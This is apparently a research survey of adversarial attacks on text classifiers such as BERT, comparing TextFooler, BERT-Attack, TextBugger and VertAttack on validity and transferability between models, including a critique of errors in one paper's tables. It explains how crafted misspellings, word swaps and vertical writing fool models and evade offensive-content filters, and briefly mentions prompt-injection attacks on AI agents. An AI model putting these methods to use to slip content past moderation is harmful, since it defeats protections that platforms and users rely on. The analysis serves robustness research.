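### What stricter checks do to success rates

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until people, on average, agreed that the altered text kept the original meaning. Each new word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one, each new sentence needed at least 0.98, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. On Rotten Tomatoes, the average meaning score rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Judges trying to pick out the altered reviews were right 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it, compared with 50%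 for guessing.

The limit on word similarity lowered the success rate the most. Without it, the attack succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity and 11.6% without the grammar check. Some of the attacks that remain are convincing. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label, but it wouldn't change how a reader understands the review.

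Valid attacks probably exist more often than the remaining 10.6% suggests. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted many replacements with similarities below these thresholds, so the strict version also rejects valid attacks. They also found that TextFooler applied its sentence limit by comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text could drift a long way in small steps. Comparing with the original at the same threshold cut success from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

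Applying the same automatic checks to all three kinds of attack would penalize typos and vertical words for looking odd, even where people still read the right label. A word-similarity limit needs a vector for both words, and a misspelling such as "godo" normally has none. A grammar checker that includes spelling will reject most typos, although readers can often correct them easily. Morris and colleagues accordingly class character-level attacks as preserving meaning but not grammar. VertAttack keeps every word but writes some of them vertically, so a program that compares sentences may receive a row of loose letters and give a low score.

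The critics tested only word substitutions. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks on the grounds that people easily notice them and software can reverse them, but neither reason shows that readers lose the meaning. The critiques cast doubt on the success rates reported for BERT-Attack, but they don't show how many of TextBugger's or VertAttack's successes would hold up in an equally careful study.

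### Validity studies in 2025 and 2026

Human checks remain small in many newer papers. *Q-FAKER* (2025) introduces an attack that alters texts without querying the target model. Four evaluators labelled 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, and their accuracy fell from 84% to 82% on one and from 97% to 94% on the other. This sample is too small to tell whether an attack is harmless or changes how people read several texts in every hundred.

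Some researchers now use language models as judges. In *LBA*, GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of original Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly. On a measure meant to show whether altered reviews keep their original meaning, five word substitution attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.2%. A low score could mean that the edits changed the meaning or that they misled GPT-4o as well as the classifier, and only human readers can settle which. However, automatic judging is cheap enough to cover every text and could at least pick out the doubtful ones for people to read.

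*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) audits 36 kinds of attack, including character edits, on programs that detect AI-written text. Three annotators read 300 pairs and judged at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. That standard suits detectors, since a change of opinion does not alter who wrote a text. It would be too weak for classifying reviews as positive or negative, because changing "a good film" to "a bad film" reverses the opinion while keeping the text fluent and on topic.

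In the lie-detection study *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote true and false personal statements to mislead a classifier. A separate group of 349 people judged how realistically each version followed from a summary of the original. The human rewrites fitted the summaries less well than the original statements did, while the models' rewrites showed no such shortfall. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, nearly a quarter of those remaining, before measuring how well the attacks worked.

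## What transferability is, how it is measured and what drives it

An attack transfers when texts that fool one model also fool another. To measure this, researchers alter texts to fool a source model, then submit the same altered texts to other models, called targets. They usually report the results in a table with a row for each source and a column for each target.

Li and colleagues did this for BERT-Attack on IMDB film reviews, using a word-based recurrent network, the 12-layer BERT and a larger BERT. The table gives each target's accuracy.

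| Source | Target: word-based network | Target: BERT | Target: larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.8% | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| Word-based network | 10.2% | 83% | 87% |
| BERT | 78% | 11.4% | 86% |
| Larger BERT | 75% | 71% | 12.4% |

The three figures near 11% are same-model attacks. The other six are transfer attacks, and none of them brings accuracy below 71%. Transfer also depends on which model the texts are made on and which they are used against. Texts made on the larger BERT cut the smaller one's accuracy to 71%, while texts made on the smaller BERT leave the larger one at 86%.

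In every row, the replacement words come from a separate copy of BERT, whichever model is the source.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) describes both query attacks and transfer attacks as black-box attacks. In a query attack, the attacker queries the target repeatedly and uses its answers to refine the text. A transfer attacker refines the text on a stand-in model instead, so the target may receive only the finished version. A website that blocks users after many near-identical submissions would therefore hinder a query attack but not a transfer attack.

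Transfer also differs from universality, which means that one change works on many texts. A phrase that makes one classifier label almost any review positive is universal for that classifier, even if it has no effect on others. Conversely, a typo might fool five classifiers on one review but none of them on any other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise separates transfer between prompts from transfer between models.

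### Two measures that can disagree

After-attack accuracy usually covers every text in the test, including those that failed to fool the source. Some researchers instead test the target only on texts that fooled the source, as Jin and colleagues did for TextFooler when they reported the other models' accuracy. The target's error rate on fooled texts is the share of those texts that it mislabels.

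The two measures can rank attacks differently. In this invented example, each attack starts from the same 100 texts.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that fool the source | 90 | 30 |
| Target's errors on those texts | 36 | 18 |
| Target's errors on the remaining texts | 1 of 10 | 7 of 70 |
| Error rate on fooled texts | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy over all 100 texts | 63% | 75% |

Attack B does better on fooled texts, but attack A does more damage overall because it fools the source three times as often. If F is the share of texts that fool the source, e₁ the target's error rate on them and e₀ its error rate on the rest, then

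target accuracy = 1 − F × e₁ − (1 − F) × e₀.

For attack A, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63.

An attacker who tests each text on the source model and posts only the successful ones cares more about the error rate on texts that fooled that model. Accuracy over all texts is more useful to a website that wants to know how well its filter would work if spammers ran every message through the attack.

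Accuracy over all texts also depends on what researchers do with failed attacks. The published algorithms for BERT-Attack and TextFooler return no text when they fail, so researchers have to decide whether to submit the original instead. DeepWordBug always returns an altered text.

With either measure, some of the target's errors may have nothing to do with the attack. On IMDB, BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the texts with which TextFooler had fooled a convolutional network, compared with 90.9% of ordinary reviews. This gap of 0.7 points probably understates how well the attack transferred, because the two figures cover different reviews. TextFooler can only fool a network on reviews that the network labelled correctly before the attack, and those are probably easier than average for BERT too. A better baseline would be BERT's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same reviews.

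### The base rate

Two copies of a model can have the same design, settings and training data and still make different mistakes, because training starts from random parameters. Researchers make texts that fool one copy and count how many also fool the other. The share that do, called the base rate, shows how much transfer the random starting parameters alone prevent.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, use base rates because some targets are easier to fool than others, whatever the source. (A different team wrote *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*.) In their example, the base rate is 90% for model A and 60% for model B. Texts made on model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. Relative to the base rates, C is a better source for B, where its rate is 10 points below the base rate, than for A, where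 it is 20 points below.

The base rate is not a strict upper limit, since Yuan and colleagues sometimes exceeded it by attacking several models at once.

An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same scores every time, so a text that fooled the source will fool it again. Other AI systems may be less predictable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to mislead AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. When the organizers repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed. Anyone testing transfer on such systems therefore needs to repeat the attack on the source too, or they will mistake ordinary variation for a failure to transfer.

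### Early tests

In 2018, Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug's typos on four recurrent networks. Two read the text in one direction and two in both. In each pair, one network started with random word vectors and the other with GloVe vectors. Texts altered to fool one network cut the others' accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, a success rate of roughly 44% to 78%.

The test conditions favoured transfer. All four networks used word lists, so a misspelled word would usually become "unknown" in each of them, whatever the typo. DeepWordBug also used its full allowance of 30 character edits instead of stopping once the source model misclassified the text. The test included no character-based or sub-word models as targets.

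TextBugger's texts transferred less well. Each was made with white-box access to one of three models, then tested on the other two and on five outside systems. The table gives success rates on Rotten Tomatoes. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the text.

| Target | Source: logistic regression | Source: convolutional network | Source: recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
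| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 26.5% | 21.4% |
| Convolutional network | 18.3% | 82.1% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network | 28.7% | 31.1% | 88.2% |
| IBM | 22.4% | 25.3% | 21.9% |
| Azure | 39.5% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| Google | 31.3% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| fastText | 19.8% | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| AWS | 29.8% | 20.5% | 18.7% |

The adversarial texts succeeded 82% to 93% of the time on the model they were made on, but 17% to 40% of the time on other models. (The main results give slightly different same-model rates for two of the networks, 85.1% and 80.2%.) TextBugger succeeded 96.8% of the time when it queried Azure directly, but texts made on other models succeeded against Azure at most 39.5% of the time.

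The best source model depended on the dataset. Logistic regression was the best source against four of the five outside systems on Rotten Tomatoes, but the worst against the same five on the longer IMDB reviews. A source that works well on short reviews may therefore be a poor choice for long ones.

On abusive comments, TextBugger's transfer rates ranged from 21.5% to 54.3%. The highest rate was against ParallelDots, a commercial service that labelled only 72.4% of ordinary comments correctly, and this low accuracy may partly explain the result.

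BERT-Attack and TextFooler both transferred better on sentence pairs than on film reviews. The table gives the range of target accuracy across all pairs of different models.

| Attack | IMDB film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 71% to 87% | 43% to 60% (MNLI) |
| TextFooler, only texts that fooled the source | 74.9% to 90.2% | 49.4% to 67.7% (SNLI) |

Text length probably explains some of the gap. An attacked IMDB review still has around 200 original words that might lead another model to the right label. TextFooler changed about 18% of the words in SNLI sentences, but these average only eight words, so much less of the original evidence remained. The models were also less accurate on sentence pairs before any attack.

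Changes in the true answer may explain more of the transfer. BERT-Attack's edits lowered people's accuracy far more on MNLI than on IMDB. If an edit changes how the two sentences in an MNLI example relate, an accurate model should change its answer, but a transfer test will count that change as another successful attack. High transfer can therefore be a sign that an attack has changed the meaning.

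### How differences between models affect transfer

Yuan and colleagues compared 63 models to find out which differences between them affect transferability most. Sixty were convolutional, one-directional recurrent or two-directional recurrent networks with one to six layers. Some of these took words as input, starting from random vectors or from one of three published sets of word vectors. Others took characters, or both words and characters through ELMo, an earlier language model. The remaining three models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

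The team attacked each model with PWWS and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the more successful ones. Both attacks took synonyms from WordNet. The team left out BERT-Attack because it cannot guarantee that its replacements are synonyms. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 texts and tested a random 500 of the successful altered texts on the other models.

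They then compared pairs of models that differed in only one respect. The table shows how far transfer fell below the target's base rate, in percentage points.

| What differed | PWWS, AG News | PWWS, Rotten Tomatoes | Genetic, AG News | Genetic, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
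| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, with the tokenizer first, but the size of the tokenizer's effect depends on the attack. Changing the tokenizer lowers the result for PWWS by nearly 29 points and for the genetic algorithm by no more than 5.

The next table shows how often PWWS texts that fooled one type of model on AG News also fooled another. Each figure is an average over many pairs of models.

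| Source | Target: words (GloVe) | Target: characters | Target: ELMo | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (GloVe) | 50.3% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 17.4% |
| Characters | 23.3% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 37.9% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family | 32.9% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

For each type of target, the best source is a model of the same type. Texts made on word-based models fool other word-based models about half the time, but character-based models only about a fifth of the time. This might be because replacing "recommend" with "recommends" makes a word-based model look up a different vector, while a character-based model receives almost the same input as before.

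The BERT family best resisted adversarial texts from the other model types. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its sub-word tokenizers and pre-training on large amounts of text explain this. Their experiment cannot separate these two causes, because only the BERT family used sub-word tokenizers and it also differed from the other 60 models in architecture and training. The experiment also used only word substitution attacks, so it does not show how much the tokenizer matters for typos or vertical words.

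### Shared important words

Attacks on different models may transfer because the models depend on the same words. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update". They replaced each word in turn with "unknown" and found that most of the models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Of the replacements for "Storage", "depot" had the largest effect on most of the models. An attacker using any of these models would probably choose similar edits.

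BERT-type models spread importance across more words, so changing a few had less effect. Character-based models gave weight to different words than the other models did. Yuan and colleagues believe these differences explain why adversarial texts made on BERT-type and character-based models transferred less well. The evidence is one example, but it fits the transfer rates.

Cox and Bunzel summarize earlier research on images that offers a similar explanation. It found that transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes, how closely its gradients match the source's, and how smoothly the source's error varies as the input changes. Gradients show which changes would affect a model most. Word importance scores serve much the same purpose in black-box attacks on text, so agreement between two models' scores would be the nearest equivalent to matching gradients.

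### Texts that barely fool the source

Many attacks stop as soon as the source model gives the wrong label, which may make them transfer badly. Xu and colleagues tested this with TextFooler and two white-box attacks, HotFlip and TYC. They generated adversarial texts against two recurrent networks and one convolutional network, then tried them on BERT.

TextFooler generally kept its texts closest to the originals, but those texts were the least effective against BERT. Xu and colleagues found that the source model gave the two labels nearly equal scores on these texts. TextFooler had changed just enough words to push each text past the decision boundary, the point at which the source model switches labels. Another model's boundary is probably somewhere else.

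Suppose an attack lowers the source model's score for "positive" from 0.95 to 0.48 and stops. The same edits might lower another model's score to only 0.62, leaving its label unchanged. One reason to expect a smaller fall on the second model is that the attacker tried many replacements and kept those that worked best on the source, so some of their effect probably comes from peculiarities of that model. The attacker could allow for this by continuing until the source's score fell to, say, 0.2, but that would usually mean changing more words.

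BERT-Attack, TextBugger and VertAttack also stop at the first wrong label. DeepWordBug does not, which may help explain why it transferred so well between the four recurrent networks. But those networks also handled typos in the same way, so the test does not isolate the effect of stopping later.

Another explanation for TextFooler's result is that it preserves meaning better than the other attacks. TYC's texts transferred best, but they were less fluent and less faithful to the originals. If TYC more often changed the opinion a text expressed, more of BERT's label changes would be correct. A cleaner test would use one attack with several stopping points and ask people to check the labels at each one.

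### Is BERT a good source?

Jin and colleagues concluded that adversarial texts made on a more accurate model transfer better, and gave BERT as their example. Yuan and colleagues, however, concluded that texts made on BERT-type models transfer slightly worse than those made on other models.

Jin and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion. The table compares BERT with the other available source model for each target model. It gives the target's accuracy on texts that fooled the source, so lower figures mean better transfer. InferSent and ESIM are older networks for comparing sentences.

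| Target | Texts made on BERT | Texts made on the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 84.1% | 74.9% (recurrent network) |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 85.1% | 84.9% (convolutional network) |
| InferSent, SNLI | 58.2% | 49.4% (ESIM) |
| ESIM, SNLI | 54.6% | 62.7% (InferSent) |

BERT was the better source for only one of the four targets. Averaging each source's results gives BERT an advantage, because the other sources' texts were also tested on BERT, the hardest target to fool. Even so, BERT ranks second of the three sources on both datasets.

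The conclusion of Yuan and colleagues also depends on the target model. Against word-based models with GloVe vectors, texts made on the BERT family succeeded 32.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for texts made on similar word-based models. Against character-based models, the BERT family was a better source than any word-based type, with a success rate of 32.8% compared with about 22%. The BERT family was also the best source for attacking other BERT-type models.

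Within the BERT family, Yuan and colleagues found that models with more pre-training data were harder to fool and made slightly better sources. This partly supports Jin and colleagues, but similarity between source and target seems to matter more than the source's accuracy. Li and colleagues' results on MNLI also suggest this. Texts made on one BERT left the other with 43% or 45% accuracy, while texts made on ESIM left them with 59% or 60%. When ESIM was the target, its accuracy was almost the same whether the source was the smaller BERT (59%) or the larger one (60%).

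Robust sources had a stronger advantage in the competition for attacking AI agents. Attacks that worked on the models that were hardest to mislead tended to work on other models too, while attacks on easier models often failed against the hardest ones. This may partly be a selection effect, since only unusually strong attacks succeed against a robust model. The result also does not show that the most accurate classifier is the best source, because accuracy and robustness are different properties.

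No single source can therefore show how vulnerable a classifier is to transfer attacks. Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with at least one source that closely resembles the target and at least one that does not. They base this on image research and have not tested it on text.

### Causal studies of 2025 and 2026

Experiments that change one condition at a time give better evidence about causes than comparisons between existing models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representations. They argue that input attacks can transfer more easily because models with similar training give similar answers to the same inputs, even though they represent those inputs differently.

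They prove this for a simplified case. Suppose a network turns input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and gives the output

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its numbers in a different arrangement. Changing the input from x to x′ affects both outputs equally, so the attack transfers perfectly. Adding a change δ to the internal numbers instead alters the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where the matrix Q describes how the two arrangements differ. These effects are equal only if the arrangements happen to line up in the right way.

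If Q is a random rotation, even the most damaging internal change for the first network will have little effect on the second. The average size of that effect, as a share of the original, is about

√(2 / (πH)).

With 768 numbers, as in the base version of BERT, this is about 3%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starts. Attacks on the images worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly less well, while attacks on the internal numbers worked much less well. Allowing larger changes made the attack stronger on the source but did not improve transfer, so continuing past the first wrong label may not always help, though changes to images may behave differently from changes to words.

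Word substitutions, typos and vertical writing all change the input, so they can transfer. But real classifiers, unlike the networks in the proof, do not give identical answers to every text, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different units. *SEP-Attack* names tokenization as one reason methods for transferring attacks between image models do not carry over directly to text.

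Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, studied the tokenizer's role using random errors rather than attacks. They took nine models that turn sentences into vectors and measured how well the models' similarity scores matched human ratings. They then removed random words or replaced random characters and measured how quickly performance fell.

For each model, they fitted the curve

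performance kept = e^(−kε),

where ε is the share of words or characters affected and k is the rate of decline. For missing words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For replaced characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. According to these curves, removing a tenth of the words leaves every model with about 86% of its original performance. Replacing a tenth of the characters leaves between 42% and 57%, depending on the model.

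Tao and colleagues trace this difference to tokenization. Removing a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, while a single wrong letter can break a word into unrelated pieces that differ from one tokenizer to another. At the same error rate, character errors disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as missing words did. Models with the same tokenizer also differed much less from one another under character errors.

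Training also mattered. Tao and colleagues trained eight language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, in the same way to recognize sentences with related meanings. The models then responded more similarly to missing words, with the average spread around the mean falling from 14.3% to 2.8%. For character errors, it fell only from 29.7% to 13.0%, so shared training did not remove the differences that came from tokenization.

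These results suggest that typos should transfer less evenly than word changes between models with different sub-word tokenizers. They also fit DeepWordBug's strong transfer between networks that all turned typos into "unknown". But Tao and colleagues used random errors, while an attacker chooses changes that exploit a particular source model. Word substitutions also insert new words, and models may respond less uniformly to new words than to missing ones.

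Writing a word vertically is close to deleting it, so different models may respond to it in similar ways. This could help explain why texts that VertAttack created using ALBERT and RoBERTa still cut BERT's accuracy to around 50%.

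## The three attacks compared on the same Rotten Tomatoes reviews

Rusert ran BERT-Attack, TextBugger and VertAttack on the same 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which average 21 words. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa each served as the source model, and all three then classified the altered reviews. Each attack therefore has nine results, three from same-model attacks and six from transfer attacks. The table gives the target model's accuracy, with same-model results in bold. The two figures with question marks are probably wrong.

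| Attack | Source | Target: BERT | Target: ALBERT | Target: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | **22.9%** | 52.3% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | ALBERT | 79.0% | **1.9%** | 78.7% |
| BERT-Attack | RoBERTa | 66.6% | 47.3% | **3.6%** |
| VertAttack | BERT | **6.7%** | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| VertAttack | ALBERT | 46.0% | **14.7%** | 45.2% |
| VertAttack | RoBERTa | 56.3% | 40.2% | **25.8%** |
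| TextBugger | BERT | **46.2%** | 52.3% (?) | 74.8% (?) |
| TextBugger | ALBERT | 85.8% | **16.1%** | 91.6% |
| TextBugger | RoBERTa | 74.1% | 56.9% | **38.2%** |

The averages are easier to compare. TextBugger has two rows because the averages in the paper's text do not match its table.

| Attack | Same-model mean | Transfer mean | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 9.5% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
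| VertAttack | 15.7% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| TextBugger, as stated in the text | 33.5% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| TextBugger, from the table | 33.5% | 72.6% | 59.6% |

### How transfer changes the ranking

BERT-Attack is the most effective of the three when the source and target are the same model, and VertAttack is the most effective when they differ. TextBugger is the least effective in both cases.

BERT-Attack's same-model lead comes from its results on ALBERT and RoBERTa, which it left with under 4% accuracy. On BERT, VertAttack was much stronger, cutting accuracy to 6.7%, while BERT-Attack cut it to 22.9%. Even an attacker who could query a BERT classifier directly would have done better with VertAttack.

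VertAttack beat BERT-Attack in all six transfer tests. It led by only 4.1 and 7.1 percentage points when ALBERT was the target, but by 10.3 to 33.5 points when the target was BERT or RoBERTa. The 4.1-point gap might be due to chance, because two independent samples of 1,000 reviews could easily differ by up to 4.4 points. Using the same reviews for both attacks probably narrows that range.

BERT-Attack's transfer results depend heavily on the source model. It fooled ALBERT almost every time, but the texts it made by attacking ALBERT left BERT and RoBERTa with about 79% accuracy. TextBugger's ALBERT texts did not visibly lower the other two models' accuracy. One likely reason is that both attacks stop at the first wrong label, which ALBERT may give after a slight edit. VertAttack's transfer results hardly depend on the source model, averaging between 45.6% and 48.3% for each of the three.

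Rusert also compares the attacks by their mean over all nine results, which puts VertAttack about 11 points ahead of BERT-Attack. This mean gives transfer twice the weight of same-model attacks, because testing three models produces six transfer results and three same-model ones. With five models, transfer would account for 20 of the 25 results.

An attacker could instead weight the two averages by how often each situation arises. If w is the share of cases in which the attacker can query the actual target, the expected accuracies are

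BERT-Attack: 9.5w + 66.5(1 − w)

VertAttack: 15.7w + 47.0(1 − w).

These are equal when w is about 0.76. On these figures, BERT-Attack is better only if the attacker can query the real target more than about 76% of the time.

### Errors in the TextBugger results

The texts that TextBugger made by attacking BERT supposedly left ALBERT with 52.3% accuracy and RoBERTa with 74.8%, the same figures as for BERT-Attack. Two different attacks are very unlikely to match twice to a tenth of a point, so this is almost certainly a copying error.

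The figures probably belong to BERT-Attack, because its six transfer results, with this pair included, give the mean that the paper states. TextBugger's do not. They average 72.6%, while the paper states 78.1%. The stated mean for all nine TextBugger results, 63.2%, agrees with 78.1%, since

(3 × 33.5 + 6 × 78.1) / 9 = 63.2.

So Rusert probably calculated both means from the correct values. If so, we can estimate the missing pair. Six results with a mean of 78.1 add up to 468.6, and the four other transfer results add up to 308.4. That leaves about 160 for the missing two, an average of 80% rather than the printed 63.6%.

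The version in the conference proceedings has the same repeated pair and the same stated means. Rusert's conclusion also gives BERT-Attack's overall mean as 46.5%, although its nine results average 47.5%. This looks like a typo and affects nothing else.

Two more TextBugger results are strange because accuracy rose under attack. On texts made to fool ALBERT, BERT's accuracy rose from 85.4% to 85.8% and RoBERTa's from 88.6% to 91.6%. BERT's net gain was only four reviews, and the attack accidentally correcting a few of BERT's mistakes would explain it.

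RoBERTa's net gain of 30 reviews is harder to explain. It had mislabelled only 114 of the originals, and TextBugger does not change reviews that ALBERT already gets wrong, which probably include many of those 114. The attack would have had to correct at least 30 of RoBERTa's remaining mistakes, plus one more for every correct label it turned into a wrong one.

Perhaps the count left out the reviews that ALBERT misclassified before the attack. The remaining reviews would be easier than average for RoBERTa too, so 91.6% could be a drop from a higher starting point. The figure could also be another copying error, and then the estimate of 160 for the missing pair would be wrong too. Rusert released code and altered texts with the paper. Rerunning TextBugger on BERT and testing the other two models on the altered reviews would show which explanation is right.

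None of this changes the order of the three attacks. If the two missing figures add up to 160%, neither can be below 60%, so VertAttack still beats TextBugger in all nine tests.

### How much of the damage survives

Another way to compare transfer is to ask how much of an attack's same-model damage carries over to other models. The three models' mean accuracy without an attack is A = 86.3%. If S is the same-model mean and T the transfer mean, then

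share that survives = (A − T) / (A − S).

| Attack | Same-model drop | Transfer drop | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VertAttack | 70.5 points | 39.2 points | 56% |
| BERT-Attack | 76.8 points | 19.8 points | 26% |
| TextBugger, stated mean | 52.8 points | 8.2 points | 15% |
| TextBugger, from the table | 52.8 points | 13.7 points | 26% |

The copying error matters here because the table's figures suggest that TextBugger's edits keep the same share of their effect when transferred as BERT-Attack's word substitutions, while the stated mean suggests that they keep much less. The stated mean is more likely to be right, but the comparison is too uncertain to show that misspellings transfer worse than word substitutions.

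The share of damage that transfers can also make a weak attack look strong. If an attack lowers accuracy by 4 points on its source model and 3 points on other models, 75% of its damage transfers. VertAttack does not have this problem, since its transfer drop is also about twice BERT-Attack's in percentage points.

### What a classifier would score without reading the text

A classifier that gave all of these reviews the same label would score 53.3% or 46.7%, depending on the label.

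VertAttack's transfer mean of 47.0% almost equals the lower figure, and four of its six transfer results are within 1.5 points of it. On average, other classifiers are about as accurate on its texts as they would be on unreadable reviews. BERT-Attack brings accuracy this close to guessing only when ALBERT is the target.

Rusert's tests of filler letters and defences support the same conclusion. The table below shows the average results for each setting. In the "adapted" rows, the attack's source model used the same defence as the target.

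| Setting | Same-model mean | Transfer mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VertAttack | 15.7% | 47.0% |
| 30% filler letters | 16.4% | 47.3% |
| White space collapsed, attack not adapted | 32.1% | 47.8% |
| White space collapsed, attack adapted | 9.9% | 47.6% |
| Word segmentation, attack not adapted | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Word segmentation, attack adapted | 7.6% | 47.5% |

The same-model mean varies from 7.6% to 49.9%, while the transfer mean stays between 47% and 51%. Guessing would produce this kind of steadiness.

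A classifier that has only lost the information in a text should not score far below 46.7%. VertAttack lowers its source model's score to 10% or 15% because it hides words and also keeps rearranging the text until the remaining letters lead that model to the wrong label. Those letters seem to have little effect on other models, but the missing words still lower their scores.

The table also suggests that BERT-Attack has little same-model advantage over VertAttack when the classifier collapses white space and the attacker allows for it. VertAttack's same-model mean is then 9.9%, close to BERT-Attack's 9.5%. Collapsing white space should hardly affect BERT-Attack, because it adds none.

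An average accuracy near 47% could come from random guessing, but it could also come from a model that correctly classifies the reviews with one or two vertical words and misclassifies the others. Two of the transfer results do not fit pure guessing. Texts created by attacking RoBERTa left BERT with 56.3% accuracy, so BERT probably still detected some of the sentiment. The same texts left ALBERT with 40.2%, so some of the push toward the wrong label apparently transferred.

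Counting how often a target model predicts each label would help separate these explanations. If it labels nearly all the altered reviews negative, or nearly all of them positive, it is giving a default answer. If it gives both labels in similar numbers, it is probably responding to something in the text. The paper reports only accuracies for the classifiers.

An attacker may only need to make a classifier fall back on its default answer. Rusert also ran VertAttack on 260 offensive messages, using BERT, ALBERT and XLNet (another language model of the same period). In the transfer tests, their accuracy fell from 76.7–78.3% to 12.9–27.5%. All the messages were offensive, so a filter that lets through anything it cannot read would score 0%. An attacker could get an insult past that filter by making the text unreadable to it, as long as people could still read the insult.

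### An attack that deletes every word

An attack that deleted every word of every review would give all classifiers the same blank text to label. If they all chose the same label, they would all score either 46.7% or 53.3%, depending on the label, whichever model the attacker used as the source. The attack would then transfer perfectly, keeping 100% of its damage compared with 56% for VertAttack, but it would be useless because people couldn't read the reviews either.

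A low transfer accuracy may only mean that the attack destroyed the text, so it does not show by itself that the attack is good. BERT-Attack leaves a review full of ordinary words that other models can still use to classify it, which makes it harder for the attack to transfer.

Adding 30% filler letters left VertAttack's transfer mean almost unchanged but made the reviews much harder for people to label. Transfer results alone therefore don't show whether people can still read the text.

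Readers classified 77% of the plain VertAttack reviews correctly, 30 points more than the average target model in a transfer attack. With filler added, readers did no better than the models. The gap between reader and model accuracy is a more useful measure than transfer accuracy alone, because it would be about zero for the deletion attack. Calculating it for BERT-Attack and TextBugger would require readers to label the reviews as altered by those attacks.

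### Unequal limits

The three attacks also worked under different rules. TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack limits the number of changed words to about eight in an average Rotten Tomatoes review. Its recipe for TextBugger has no such limit but requires the altered review to have a much higher sentence similarity to the original. Neither recipe changes stop words, which usually include "not", a word that can reverse the meaning of a review. VertAttack has none of these limits, so it can write "not" vertically.

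The rules on which replacement words are allowed can matter more than the attack's search method. Yoo and colleagues tried ten search methods against BERT on 500 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. When each replacement's word vector had to be close to the original word's, the methods succeeded 17.0% to 21.8% of the time. When replacements came from the thesaurus HowNet, with no such limit on individual words, they succeeded 48.8% to 82.4% of the time.

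Morris and colleagues found that unequal limits had produced a wrong ranking of two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier team had for an attack based on a genetic algorithm, but TextFooler had looser limits. Morris and colleagues therefore gave both search methods the same limits and ran them against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

| Search method | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with strict limits |
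|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% |

The genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often both times, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. Changing the search method shifted the success rate by less than 4 points, while changing the limits shifted it by more than 80. The gaps between the three attacks in Rusert's comparison are much smaller than the effect of changing the limits.

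The limits probably lowered TextBugger's success rate more than BERT-Attack's. BERT-Attack flipped nearly every review that ALBERT and RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so looser limits could hardly have improved those results. TextBugger failed much more often, particularly on BERT, and its strict similarity limit is an obvious possible cause. Its last place may therefore be due to the recipe's settings as much as to any weakness of misspellings as an attack.

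Looser limits alone would not necessarily help BERT-Attack transfer either, because it would still stop as soon as the source model gave the wrong label. How much of a word's sentiment each step removes may matter more. When BERT-Attack replaces "charming" with "quirky", another model can still detect some praise in the new word, whereas VertAttack leaves a row of separate letters.

Applying the same similarity limit to all three attacks would penalize vertical words that people can still read, so a cap on the number of changed words would be fairer. Researchers could, for example, choose the four most important words in each review and change all four with every attack, even if fewer changes fool the source model.

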